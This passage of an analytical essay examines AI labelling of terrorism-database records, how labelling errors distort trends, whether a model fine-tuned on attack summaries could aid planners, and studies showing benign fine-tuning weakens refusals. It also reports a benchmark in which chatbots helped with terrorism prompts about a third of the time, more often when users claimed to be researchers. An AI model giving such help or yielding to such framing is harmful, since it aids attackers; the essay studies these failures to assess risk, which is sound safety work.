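This doesn't show that current models would do the job badly. START's *June News* reports 2,976 T2V crimes over three years, or about 83 a month, which are much easier to check by hand than the GTD's thousand a month.

Carlos Colon, lead author on the 2024 experiments, has also evaluated AI for T2V. In START's *Researcher Spotlight*, published in June 2026, he says that human expertise is still essential for parts of the work. He would like to solve two problems that had already caused trouble in 2024. News digests need splitting into separate events, and details of a single event are often scattered across several articles.

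Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4o-mini did, and cost is less of an obstacle than it was. At the price Denney and DiGiuseppe paid for GPT-6 Luna in 2026, 50 million comparisons would cost about $700. The actual cost could be several times higher because news articles are longer than the texts in their studies, but using embeddings first to rule out obviously unrelated pairs would reduce it.

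START's 2024 conclusion is therefore weak evidence against automation today. It would be fairly easy to run a current model on the same 500 articles and compare its groups with the staff's 371. Until someone publishes such a test, a project could reasonably let a model do the first pass at every stage, while people check samples of what it accepts and rejects and decide the doubtful cases.

### How labelling errors distort trends

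Researchers usually want to know how the number of attacks changes over time. A model's mistakes matter less for this if they cancel out. If it misses ten kidnappings and wrongly labels ten other attacks as kidnappings, the total is still right. But if it misses more kidnappings than it wrongly adds every month, the cumulative total falls further below the true count.

In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) compared each model's cumulative counts for 2017–2020 with START's. Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which had not been fine-tuned on conflict data, all counted too few bombings. They sometimes counted too many attacks of rare types and sometimes too few. Brandt and colleagues warn that such errors could mislead studies that use cumulative counts to find turning points in terrorism.

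Fine-tuned models can have this problem too. START's coders gave each event an average of 0.963 labels, not counting "unknown". ConfliBERT gave 0.907, about 2,100 too few over the whole test set, while ConflLlama gave 0.975, about 450 too many. ConfliBERT classifies individual events better, but ConflLlama comes closer to the coders' total. The errors are proportionally much larger for some rare attack types. A chart based on Confli-mBERT's labels, for example, would show about 62 hijackings instead of 154.

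If a model always missed the same share of attacks, the trend would still have the right shape. It can go wrong when the mix of attacks changes, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of assassinations and labels 10% of armed assaults as assassinations:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real assassinations | 100 | 100 |
| Real armed assaults | 500 | 1,000 |
| Assassinations correctly labelled | 80 | 80 |
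| Armed assaults labelled as assassinations | 50 | 100 |
| Assassinations in the model's data | 130 | 180 |

The data would show a 38% rise in assassinations when there was none. To correct this, researchers can have people label a random sample of events from each year, estimate the model's error rates and adjust the totals. So a project still needs some human coding even if it uses a model for all its labels.

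Human decisions can distort trends as well. The GTD includes the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, although investigators found no clear political motive. According to an article for Stratfor, a security-risk analysis company, deaths from terrorism in North America rose by 70% that year with the shooting included and fell by 10% without it. In 2023, Alexander Fürniß and Tobias Müller reported in the German magazine *Katapult* that many GTD records for Germany contained inconsistencies, which they attributed to a shortage of time and staff. The records are widely used, and the GTD was START's most-accessed dataset in 2025.

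### Changes of collector and the dispute over trends

The GTD's changes of collector also create some false trends, because the four organisations did not all work in the same way:

| Period of attacks | Collector | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1997 | Pinkerton | As attacks happened |
| January 1998 – March 2008 | Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies | Mostly in retrospect |
| April 2008 – October 2011 | Institute for the Study of Violent Groups | Soon after attacks |
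| November 2011 – 2020 | START | Soon after attacks |

Data collected in retrospect missed some attacks because certain news sources were no longer available. The number of recorded attacks rose sharply in 2012, partly because START had a more efficient system. START's *Data Collection Methodology* advises researchers to adjust for breaks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012.

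Robert Pape and colleagues argued in The Washington Post in 2014 that these changes had produced a misleading rise in suicide attacks. They compared the GTD with their own database, from the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism (CPOST):

| Database | Suicide attacks in 2007 | Suicide attacks in 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTD | 359 | 619 | +72% |
| CPOST | 521 | 423 | −19% |

Pape and colleagues said that CPOST had used the same method throughout. They quoted GTD officials as saying that the GTD applied the same standards to every period, but disagreed with them. Even if the officials were right, a more thorough search finds more attacks under the same standards. START makes this point in its codebook when discussing the increase in 2012.

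Better searching is probably only part of the explanation, though. The GTD had 162 fewer suicide attacks than CPOST in 2007 but 196 more in 2013. If the only problem were that the GTD had missed attacks in 2007, the two databases should roughly agree in 2013. They probably also have different rules for what to count or which sources to accept, and only a comparison of individual records could show how much each factor matters.

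A model like ConflLlama can't repair these breaks, because it labels only the attacks somebody has already recorded. It may also learn differences between the organisations' labelling habits. One advantage is that a researcher could use the same saved model to relabel every summary since 1998, whereas human teams change every few years. The summaries would still reflect the habits of whoever wrote them.

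Switching from human coders to a model would create another break in the data. If a database had human labels through 2020 and model labels afterwards, a fall in hijackings in 2021 might only mean that the model misses them. To measure the difference, the project could have people and the model label the same events for a year before switching.

### Why a wrong label matters more in security work

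Meher and Brandt state that ConflLlama is for research, not for "operational security decisions or prognostications". They warn that over-classification (applying a label too often) could send resources to the wrong place.

Suppose a police force used ConflLlama to sort incoming reports. Some would describe ordinary crimes and accidents, which the model has no category for. It might label a gas explosion as a bombing and several robberies as armed assaults. A commander who saw only the totals could mistake these errors for a wave of terrorism and move officers away from where they were needed.

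Confusing two real attack types could also do harm. Meher and Brandt report an F1 of only 0.35 for barricade incidents. If ConflLlama labelled one as a kidnapping, the label would wrongly suggest that the attackers had taken the hostages elsewhere. Researchers can correct such a mistake in the next version of a dataset, but police may have to act on the first report.

Other developers do intend their tools for security use. *Data Connects Us* describes an AI tool from the University of Arizona that is meant to help governments and law enforcement forecast violent unrest and prepare for it. ConflLlama's test scores can't show whether a model is good enough for security use, because they measure agreement with START's labels for past attacks. A police force would need to test a tool on the reports it receives, including the many that have nothing to do with terrorism, and have somebody read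 the original report before acting on a label.

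## The argument that a model trained on attack records could help plan attacks

ConflLlama would probably be of almost no use to someone planning an attack. It learned mainly from short summaries of published news, its training run used each event about once, and anyone who wants the records can search the database itself. However, its adapter, though small compared with the rest of the model, is large enough to hold all the text used to train it, so the common reassurance that it is too small to store that text is mistaken. A model trained for longer, on more detailed documents, could be a greater risk.

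### Dual use and uplift

A technology is *dual-use* if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Puscas applies the term to language models in *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Armed forces can use them for planning, intelligence work and wargames, while malicious users may seek help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation.

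Calling a model dual-use is little help in judging how dangerous it is, because so many tools are dual-use. A better measure is *uplift*, which is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available sources already give. Suppose somebody needs ten facts for a harmful project and could find nine of them in a library. A model that supplies those nine gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming, while one that supplies only the tenth might give a lot.

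A model can also provide uplift by saving time. If a library search would take a month and the model takes a minute, the model has helped even though it supplied nothing new. A comparison with other sources therefore has to include how much effort they take to use, as well as whether they exist.

### The concern as four premises

Warnings about terrorists and language models mostly concern general chatbots. In a related warning about specialised models, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) says that people often share adapters trained on data they would not publish, such as clinical notes, and that an adapter may contain enough information to expose some of that data.

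It is hard to find a developed version of the argument about ConflLlama itself. Meher and Brandt describe the GTD as sensitive data on their model card, but their ethics notes don't discuss whether the model could help someone plan an attack. The following premises are a reconstruction of the concern:

1. Attack records contain information that would help someone plan an attack.
2. Fine-tuning stores this information in the model.
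3. A user can get the information out again in a usable form.
4. The result is better than what the user could get elsewhere.

All four conditions must be true for the model to give uplift through its training data. Because each can be partly true, it is useful to estimate how much of the danger remains after accounting for all four.

### What a planner could learn from the records

According to START's codebook, summaries should note how an attack happened, so they can contain some information about method. But they are short and based on news reports, which usually describe what happened and who was hurt. Reporters often don't know how the attackers prepared, and the database omits plots that ended before anyone left to carry them out.

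The coded fields are also too coarse to explain how to carry out an attack. For example, START merged its separate weapon categories for knives and other sharp objects into one. That level of detail is sensible for comparing countries but doesn't help someone plan an attack.

The records are more informative together than individually. Someone with the whole database could compare how often different types of attack succeeded, or how many people they killed, across countries and years. This is probably the best argument that the GTD has some value to someone planning an attack.

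ConflLlama is badly suited to providing that kind of information. Its training passages left out the fields for casualties, weapons and success. Even with those fields, a language model couldn't reliably count thousands of training records from memory, while a spreadsheet can count them exactly.

### How much an adapter can store

The adapter has about 21 million trained weights. Tan and colleagues tested how much information adapters can store by training them on sequences of random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits.

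Random text is useful here because grammar and general knowledge don't help to predict it. If a trained model predicts a sequence better than chance, it must have stored something about that sequence. The number of stored bits, *m*, is

$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ 704 - \ell(x)\right), \qquad \ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

where *p(x)* is the probability the trained model gives to the sequence *x*. If *ℓ(x)* falls to 300 bits, for example, the model has stored 404 bits of the sequence. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total stored stopped rising much, then divided that total by the number of trained weights.

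They found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight on a very small language model. On two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and this was still rising when training ended. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, had used the same method on whole models and found about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small models trained on random labels.

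| Estimate | Bits per weight | Capacity of 21 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, random labels | 0.8 | 2.1 MB |
| Adapters on models with 0.5–1.5 billion weights | 2.0–2.5 | 5.2–6.6 MB |
| Adapters on a model with 2.2 million weights | 2.0–3.4 | 5.2–8.9 MB |
| Whole GPT-style models | 3.6 | 9.4 MB |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that whole models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so the 0.8 figure is an outlier. ConflLlama's adapter is also of a type that stores a relatively large amount for its size. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on attention layers, and Meher and Brandt adapted both in ConflLlama. But Tan and colleagues didn't test adapters on a model as large as Llama 3 8B, so the 5 to 9 MB estimate is an extrapolation.

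### The adapter has room for the training text

The size of the GTD's text is also a rough estimate. If 140,000 events have summaries averaging 50 words, or 300 characters, all the summaries would take up 42 MB as plain text, and the roughly 8,000 used to train ConflLlama would take up 2.4 MB.

Llama can already predict much of an ordinary English sentence, so the adapter would only have to store the rest. ConflLlama's training logs give a rough idea of how much that is. The loss started at 1.95, or 2.8 bits per token (1.95 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). At that rate, a 100-token passage, including the headings and labels, contains about 280 bits that were new to Llama.

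| | As plain text | Information new to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The 8,000 events used in training | 2.4 MB | 0.3 MB |
| All 140,000 summaries | 42 MB | 4.9 MB |
| Capacity of the adapter, at 2.0–3.4 bits per weight | – | 5.2–8.9 MB |

By this estimate, the adapter could hold the training passages nearly 19 times over, even at 2 bits per weight. It would still have room for them if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. It might also just hold every summary in the database, but that comparison is too close to rely on because the number and length of the summaries are guesses.

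Capacity is only an upper limit, though. Researchers measured it by training adapters for many thousands of steps on the same sequences, solely to store as much as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less of it. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, out of a capacity of several million bits.

### Why one pass probably stored very little

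Training on each event only once probably kept ConflLlama from memorising many records. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by planting secret eight-digit numbers in a set of fictional personnel records. Each number appeared 1, 4 or 16 times in the set, and the model trained on the whole set three times. A random eight-digit number contains about 26.4 bits. The last column below gives the typical chance, calculated from their averages, that the model would write the number correctly in one attempt.

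| Copies in the training set | Times used in training | Bits stored | Chance of writing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After three uses, the adapter had stored about a sixth of the information, far too little to reproduce the number. If ConflLlama stored the same share of each passage, it kept about 48 bits per event, or 48 kilobytes in total. That is enough to make some details of an event more likely to appear in its output, but too little to reproduce a summary.

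ConflLlama might have stored more than this each time it trained on an event, because its base model is 16 times as large as the one in the experiment and Meher and Brandt used twice the learning rate. But it trained on each event only once, instead of three times as in the experiment. Nearly identical summaries, such as those for simultaneous bombings, may be an exception, because training on several of them has much the same effect as training on one repeatedly.

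The training logs fit this account. Because training makes a single pass over the data, every batch contains events the model hasn't trained on yet, so the logged loss measures how well it predicts new summaries. The fall from 1.95 to 0.88 must therefore come from patterns that many summaries share, rather than from memorising the events being predicted.

Most of the information about terrorism in ConflLlama must come from Llama itself. At Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight, Llama's 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 GB, at least 400 times as much as the adapter could. Llama 3's pretraining text was far larger, at about 7 terabytes by their estimate, so Llama can't have stored most articles word for word. But it probably learned the main facts about attacks that thousands of articles described. Removing the adapter would leave that information in place.

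### What the model can write

ConflLlama normally outputs attack types, such as "Hostage Taking (Kidnapping) | Armed Assault", which would not help someone plan an attack. Meher and Brandt say they did not design it to identify perpetrators, locations or targets.

A model can still write text outside its intended use. ConflLlama almost certainly learned to predict summaries as well as labels, so if a user gave it only the opening of a passage, it would probably continue with a summary in START's style.

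That summary would most likely describe an attack that never happened. The model has learned the general pattern of GTD summaries much better than the content of any particular one, so it would combine a typical date, place and outcome into a plausible account. A reader would have to check the database to find out whether the event was real, and could have searched it without using the model. Even if the event was real, the summary would have the same limited detail as other GTD summaries.

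ConflLlama would also be a poor assistant for anyone who wanted to ask it questions, because it probably had no training in following requests.

Researchers could check how much GTD text the model has stored. Meher and Brandt report no such test on their model card, but it would be simple for them to run:

- Take 500 summaries used in training and 500 similar ones that were not.
- Give ConflLlama the first ten words of each and let it continue.
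- Count how often it reproduces the rest, or its distinctive details, in each group.
- Repeat the test with the same Llama model before fine-tuning.

The test needs the summaries left out of training because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a model can produce a text without having memorised it. "No group claimed responsibility", for example, is easy to guess. Only a higher success rate on the training summaries than on those left out would suggest that the model had stored them. The comparison with untuned Llama would show whether Llama had already learned the text from the web.

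I expect a small difference between the two groups and very few complete summaries. A large difference would be a reason to recheck the storage estimate.

### What a planner could get without the model

ConflLlama is at best a partial and unreliable copy of the GTD's facts about past attacks. The downloadable GTD file has every field and no invented events, and it is easier to use than anything a person could extract from the model.

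The download form lets START refuse people, while anyone can download ConflLlama anonymously. This difference would matter if the model contained records that the public couldn't otherwise see. But START took the summaries from published news and shows them on a public website, so the form restricts access to a convenient file more than to the information.

Meher points out that general models were also trained on much of the same news. This weakens the argument that fine-tuning on attack records would give a planner extra help. A general model has probably already learned what a specialised model learned from reports of attacks, and from longer versions of those reports.

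Their training data also include more troubling material. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist text in Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of about 3 trillion tokens. They had several language models flag possible extremism in a random sample of 200,000 documents, then rechecked the flagged texts with another model. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, closely read 30 of the remaining texts.

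Of those 30 texts, 10 contained extremist narratives and 6 were hate speech. The rest included news reports and political discussions that were hard to interpret out of context. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 1 in 2,000 documents contains extremist or hateful content. That would be 2.5 million documents in a collection of 5 billion, and still 250,000 if the estimate were ten times too high. Most of Dolma comes from widely used web collections, so other general models have probably trained on many of the same documents.

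This is good evidence that a model would still be trained on extremist text if attack summaries were removed, but much weaker evidence about whether it could help plan attacks. The extremist texts mainly expressed ideology and hatred, and only two of the 30 explicitly called for violence. None contained jihadist narratives, though 30 texts are too few to show that such material is rare. Text that encourages violence may be dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to carry out an attack.

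For ConflLlama, the argument is weak at every step. The records contain little about method, one pass of training probably stored only fragments of them, and the model is a poor way to retrieve those fragments. Since the database and the news are available anyway, the adapter should give an attacker almost no additional help.

### Encoders

Other systems make some of the premises stronger. The following table shows the main differences from ConflLlama:

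| System | What becomes stronger | What still limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder that classifies attacks | Storage, if it trains for longer | It returns only scores |
| Forecaster | Uplift, if its forecasts contain something new | Predictions are broad and often wrong |
| Text generator trained on fuller documents | Useful content, storage and usable output | The documents may already be public |
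| Model adapted for military planning | Useful content and usable output | Access may be restricted |
| General model that searches the GTD | Usable output | The GTD contains little about method |

Confli-mBERT probably stored more about the GTD than ConflLlama did, because Meher trained all 149 million of its weights over five passes through the events. But it returns nine numbers for any text, so a planner has no practical way to read the records back. Someone might be able to test whether a particular summary was in its training data, but only if they already had the summary.

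Storing information about attacks in a model isn't dangerous by itself. If a project only needs labels, using an encoder removes most of the concern about output, and on present results it also gives better labels.

### Forecasting models

Forecasters use records of past attacks to estimate what will happen next. Most use dates, places and coded categories instead of text. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), for example, forecasts the number of GTD incidents without using the written descriptions.

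In *Learning future terrorist targets through temporal meta-graphs*, Campedelli, Bartulovic and Carley (2021) used GTD records of attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq from 2001 to 2018. For each two-day window, they recorded which tactics, weapons and broad types of target occurred together and calculated how central each was in the resulting network. They then trained neural networks to predict which types of target would be most central in the next two days.

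They compared five kinds of neural network with a baseline that assumed nothing would change. The best was a bidirectional LSTM, a network designed for sequences. The network measures also produced better forecasts than plain counts of each tactic, weapon and target, which suggests that how these features occur together holds some information about what comes next.

A team led by Andre Python forecast where attacks would happen across much of the world. According to Zhejiang University, where Python works, the team used 26,551 grid cells of 50 km by 50 km and about 21 million cell-week combinations. The Next Web's *Scientists have developed models to predict terrorist attacks* (2021) reported that the models were accurate in regions already affected by terrorism, but that sporadic attacks elsewhere were almost impossible to predict.

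The United States is harder to forecast because attacks there are rare. *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data* tested whether local news could help predict an attack in a given state on a given date. The best model had an AUC of at least 0.667 in four of the five states studied.

That is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but most of the model's warnings would still be false alarms. Suppose a state has attacks on 10 days out of 1,000, and a model of roughly this quality flags 40% of the days with attacks and 20% of the days without. It would flag 4 days with attacks and 198 without, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right.

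These forecasts are more useful to defenders than to attackers. A government wants to know what many groups are likely to do, while a group planning an attack already knows its own intentions. That group would learn almost nothing from a forecast that attacks are common in a region that has had many of them.

Forecasts could become sensitive if police used them to decide where to send officers, because someone who saw them might learn which places would have less protection. The help to an attacker would then come from what the forecasts revealed about police deployment, and withholding the GTD would not prevent it.

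A model that predicted which attacks succeed would be closer to what a planner wants. The GTD marks each attack as successful or not, so researchers could train such a model. But the database leaves out plots that were stopped early, which makes attacks look more likely to succeed than they are. Suppose 100 groups begin planning attacks, the police stop 60 before they set out, and 30 of the other 40 succeed. The success rate in the GTD would be 75%, although only 30% of the groups that began planning succeeded.

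Anyone who used the model to help plan an attack would therefore be badly misled about their chances of success. Still, a model that predicted success from detailed descriptions of possible attacks would call for much more caution than ConflLlama, because its normal use would include comparing attack plans.

### Text generators trained on fuller documents

Some specialised models write answers instead of labels. The developer of *Conflict Risk 9B Full* fine-tuned a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on conflict records and travel-risk data to make its responses more sensitive to risk. Training took 26 hours, while ConflLlama took about one hour. The model card is vague about the data and describes preprocessing only as having "likely included" turning examples into instructions or conversations.

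A model like this is better at returning what it has learned because users can ask it questions, but that doesn't in itself make it dangerous. Advice about which areas to avoid is useful to many travellers, and if the training records are as brief as the GTD's, they contain little about methods for the model to repeat.

The risk would rise if a developer used more detailed sources. Full news articles would add some context, mostly about events and people. Court exhibits or investigators' technical reports could contain far more about how attackers prepared. A model trained on those documents to answer questions would fit the first three premises much better than ConflLlama does.

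Repetition would also help a model store text. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the adapter stored 72% of the information in an eight-digit number after 12 uses, so several passes over a small collection with repeated passages could make an adapter store a lot of its text. But the same adapter stored none of the secret numbers when trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. It hardly ever produced a correct number by chance, so it got almost no reward for doing so.

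How much the model helped a planner would then depend mostly on the documents. If they were confidential, the model could spread information that people couldn't otherwise get. If they were public but scattered across thousands of pages, the model might save a planner time. If they were already easy to find and search, the model would help much less.

### Military versions of Llama

Two other adaptations of Llama are examples of models intended for planning. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned a Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records to build ChatBIT, which answers questions on military subjects. A few days later, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for US national security work, including planning operations. Its training material included military doctrine and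 international humanitarian law.

ConflLlama may start from nearly the same base model as Defense Llama, but its training has a different purpose. Defense Llama was trained on doctrine, which explains how to plan and organise an operation, while ConflLlama was trained on GTD summaries, which report what happened in an attack. Defense Llama and ChatBIT also answer questions, so users can describe a situation and ask what to do. Their output is therefore much closer to planning help than ConflLlama's, in both content and form.

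Neither model is evidence that fine-tuning makes Llama good at planning. Building one suggests that an organisation expects some benefit, but measuring uplift would require comparing people who use the model with similar people who use a general model and the same documents. Results from military users might not apply to a small terrorist group, which lacks their trained colleagues and equipment.

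Anyone can download ConflLlama, whereas Scale AI offered Defense Llama only within controlled government systems. Open access is much easier to justify for a model that labels past attacks than for one meant to help plan operations.

### General models that search the database

A general model can use the GTD without fine-tuning. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the database for records relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. The records don't have to be stored in the model's weights, so the limits on ConflLlama's memory don't apply.

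A model that could group similar events, summarise hundreds of records and point to the original entries would be much more useful than ConflLlama for almost any question about past attacks. It would save historians a lot of time, and might do the same for someone planning an attack who was looking for broad patterns.

The search would still return only what the GTD contains. If a summary doesn't explain how the attackers prepared, the model can't get those details from the database. It might supply them from its general training or from other websites, but it could have done that without the GTD. The risk from this kind of system therefore depends far more on what the general model will answer than on whether it can search the database.

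## Evidence on how AI models respond to and are used by terrorists

General chatbots sometimes help people who say they are planning an attack. In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave help that the organisation judged to go beyond what a web search would easily find. Attackers have also consulted chatbots before real attacks. There is much less evidence that the chatbots made those attacks possible or deadlier, and none of the cases described below involved a model trained on attack records.

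### Capability and willingness

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability to help an attacker from its willingness to do so. Capability limits the help the model could give, and willingness determines how much of that help a user gets. Hadley is the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit in London, and his article appeared in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

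A useful test of a model's danger has to measure both whether it refuses and whether it can answer correctly. Suppose a smaller model answers a dangerous chemistry question but gets the chemistry wrong, while a larger model could answer it correctly but refuses. Neither has helped, yet a test that only counts refusals would rate the smaller model as more dangerous, and a test that only measures chemistry knowledge would pick the larger one.

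Developers can't easily remove the dangerous knowledge, because much of it also makes a model useful to students and chemists. Instead, they rely heavily on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can weaken those refusals, even when nobody intends it to.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, chat models that are now long out of date, on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. Both models then responded less safely to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might undo the models' safety training, or that training them to be more helpful might make them less likely to refuse.

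Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested the first explanation on newer models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all with harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The type of training data made a large difference, as these totals from their results show:

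| Training data | Fine-tuned versions | Versions with clearly weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General or coding instructions with answers | 90 | 81 |
| Maths problems or medical exam questions | 48 | 3 |

The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% when fitted with an adapter trained on general or coding instructions, and 0.3% to 1.4% when the adapter was trained on maths or medical questions.

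To test whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two using each original model's internal activations. They then applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. With activations from the end of the user's request, the classifier separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in every version. With activations from just before the model's answer began, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weaker refusals and 87% in the others.

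The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but they refused the harmful ones less often. This is good evidence that they hadn't simply forgotten the difference. It doesn't show exactly what caused the drop in refusals, because the classifier detects information in the model without showing whether the model uses it.

A model can also become less safe after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The three exceptions in the table were all versions of OLMo 2, whose rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points after training on maths problems.

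### Results from specialised fields

Fine-tuning for a professional field can have the same effect. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, studied models adapted to telecommunications and measured how often they gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Telecom training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dataset of 80 questions | 17.5% |
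| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dataset of 8,000 questions | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dataset of 600,000 questions | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 12.2% |
| Plain Llama 3 8B | Telecom text, then general instructions without refusals | 78.2% |

Even 80 questions about telecom standards had an effect. The figure in the last row is far higher for a different reason. That model's developers started from a plain model with no safety training and taught it to follow instructions without including examples of refusals, so it had little safety training to lose.

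The damage is also fairly easy to limit. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the largest dataset, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 10.1% of the time, slightly below its original rate, and the added refusals did not change its accuracy on telecom questions.

Medical models show a similar pattern. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen models they are based on. The smaller medical model had an average safety score of 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its base model, and the larger one scored 4.85, compared with 6.40.

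The effect can be small, however. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used QLoRA to adapt three small chat models to healthcare, law and finance. Among the models with safety training, the share of harmful requests they did not refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and 10.3 points at most. Much of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions or classification tasks, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that such data usually does little damage.

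Paramkusham's scoring may also miss some harmful answers. It counts an answer as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appears in the first 600 characters, even if the answer then helps anyway. Paramkusham found and corrected an error that had the opposite effect. The scoring software didn't recognise curly apostrophes, so it missed refusals that contained them and made one model look several times more harmful than it was.

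### ConflLlama had no trained refusals to lose

None of this applies to ConflLlama, because Meher and Brandt started from a base Llama 3 model. Peaceuai's *model_6*, an unrelated model, was built from the same file, and its page lists that file as a compressed copy of Meta-Llama-3-8B, the base version.

The lack of refusals isn't reassuring in itself. The telecom model in the last row of the table started from much the same base and gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. But its developers had trained it to answer questions, whereas Meher and Brandt trained ConflLlama only to complete a fixed passage about an attack. Anyone who wants a Llama model without refusals can also download Meta's plain version, so ConflLlama adds nothing new in that respect.

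If Meher and Brandt had started from an Instruct model, its refusals might well have survived fine-tuning, because labelling attacks is a narrow task, closer to answering exam questions than to following general instructions. The comparison is only approximate, though, because their training passages weren't laid out as conversations.

Fine-tuning is more likely to weaken refusals in conversational models. One such model is *Conflict Risk 9B Full*, the travel-risk model, which its developer trained on about 50,000 records. If those records were written as general questions and answers, Cao and colleagues' results suggest that any refusals in the original model could have become much weaker. The developer could check by comparing how the original and fine-tuned models respond to the same harmful requests.

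People can also remove refusals from open-weight models deliberately, and altered copies are available online.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Most safety tests cover harmful requests in general or particular dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Tech Against Terrorism built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism specifically, and published the first results in July 2026.

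The organisation listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them in this pilot. It gave prompts to 27 models, including 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some said the user was a researcher.

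| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that began with a refusal but helped anyway | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |

About a third of all answers gave real help and 43% weren't full refusals, so roughly three-quarters of the answers that didn't fully refuse were useful by Tech Against Terrorism's standard. The 15% figure is also a reason for tests not to look only at how an answer begins.

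The effect of the stated purpose is harder to interpret. The technical content of the request stayed the same, so claiming to be a researcher shouldn't be enough to get an answer that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. But models should answer some requests from people who say they are researchers, because historians, police trainers and journalists do ask about terrorism. It is fair to conclude that many models rely too much on what users say about themselves, but not that every answer to a self-described researcher helps a terrorist.

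Refusals also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Hadley suggests that developers trained their models to refuse the questions they expected. This is plausible, since safety teams probably think of explosives first.

*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, gives the number of requests as "more than 2,300", while Tech Against Terrorism's own figure is almost 2,500. This difference is too small to affect the overall findings. DW's article puts the share of usable answers at 32%.

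### The comparison with web search

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but it is a poor measure of uplift, the help a model adds beyond other available sources. To assess uplift, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each prompt and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The organisation then graded how much the model's answer added to that material.

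Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Hadley writes that nine of them gave technically accurate material that an attacker could act on.

The comparison with a search agent's results is the benchmark's best feature, because it addresses the common objection that everything is on the internet anyway. But it depends heavily on how well the agent searches. If the agent missed a page that a patient person would have found, the model would get credit for information that was already public. The comparison also covers only the text of the answers, not what people can do with them, and many practical obstacles remain after someone has read an accurate explanation.

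The count of 15 models is less reliable than the overall share, because a single answer was enough to include a model. If a model answered 20 questions about such weapons and the graders wrongly judged 2% of answers to go beyond public information, the model would have a one-in-three chance of being counted through grading error alone. Publishing the number of answers from each model that were judged to go beyond public information would be more informative.

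### How far to trust the one-third figure

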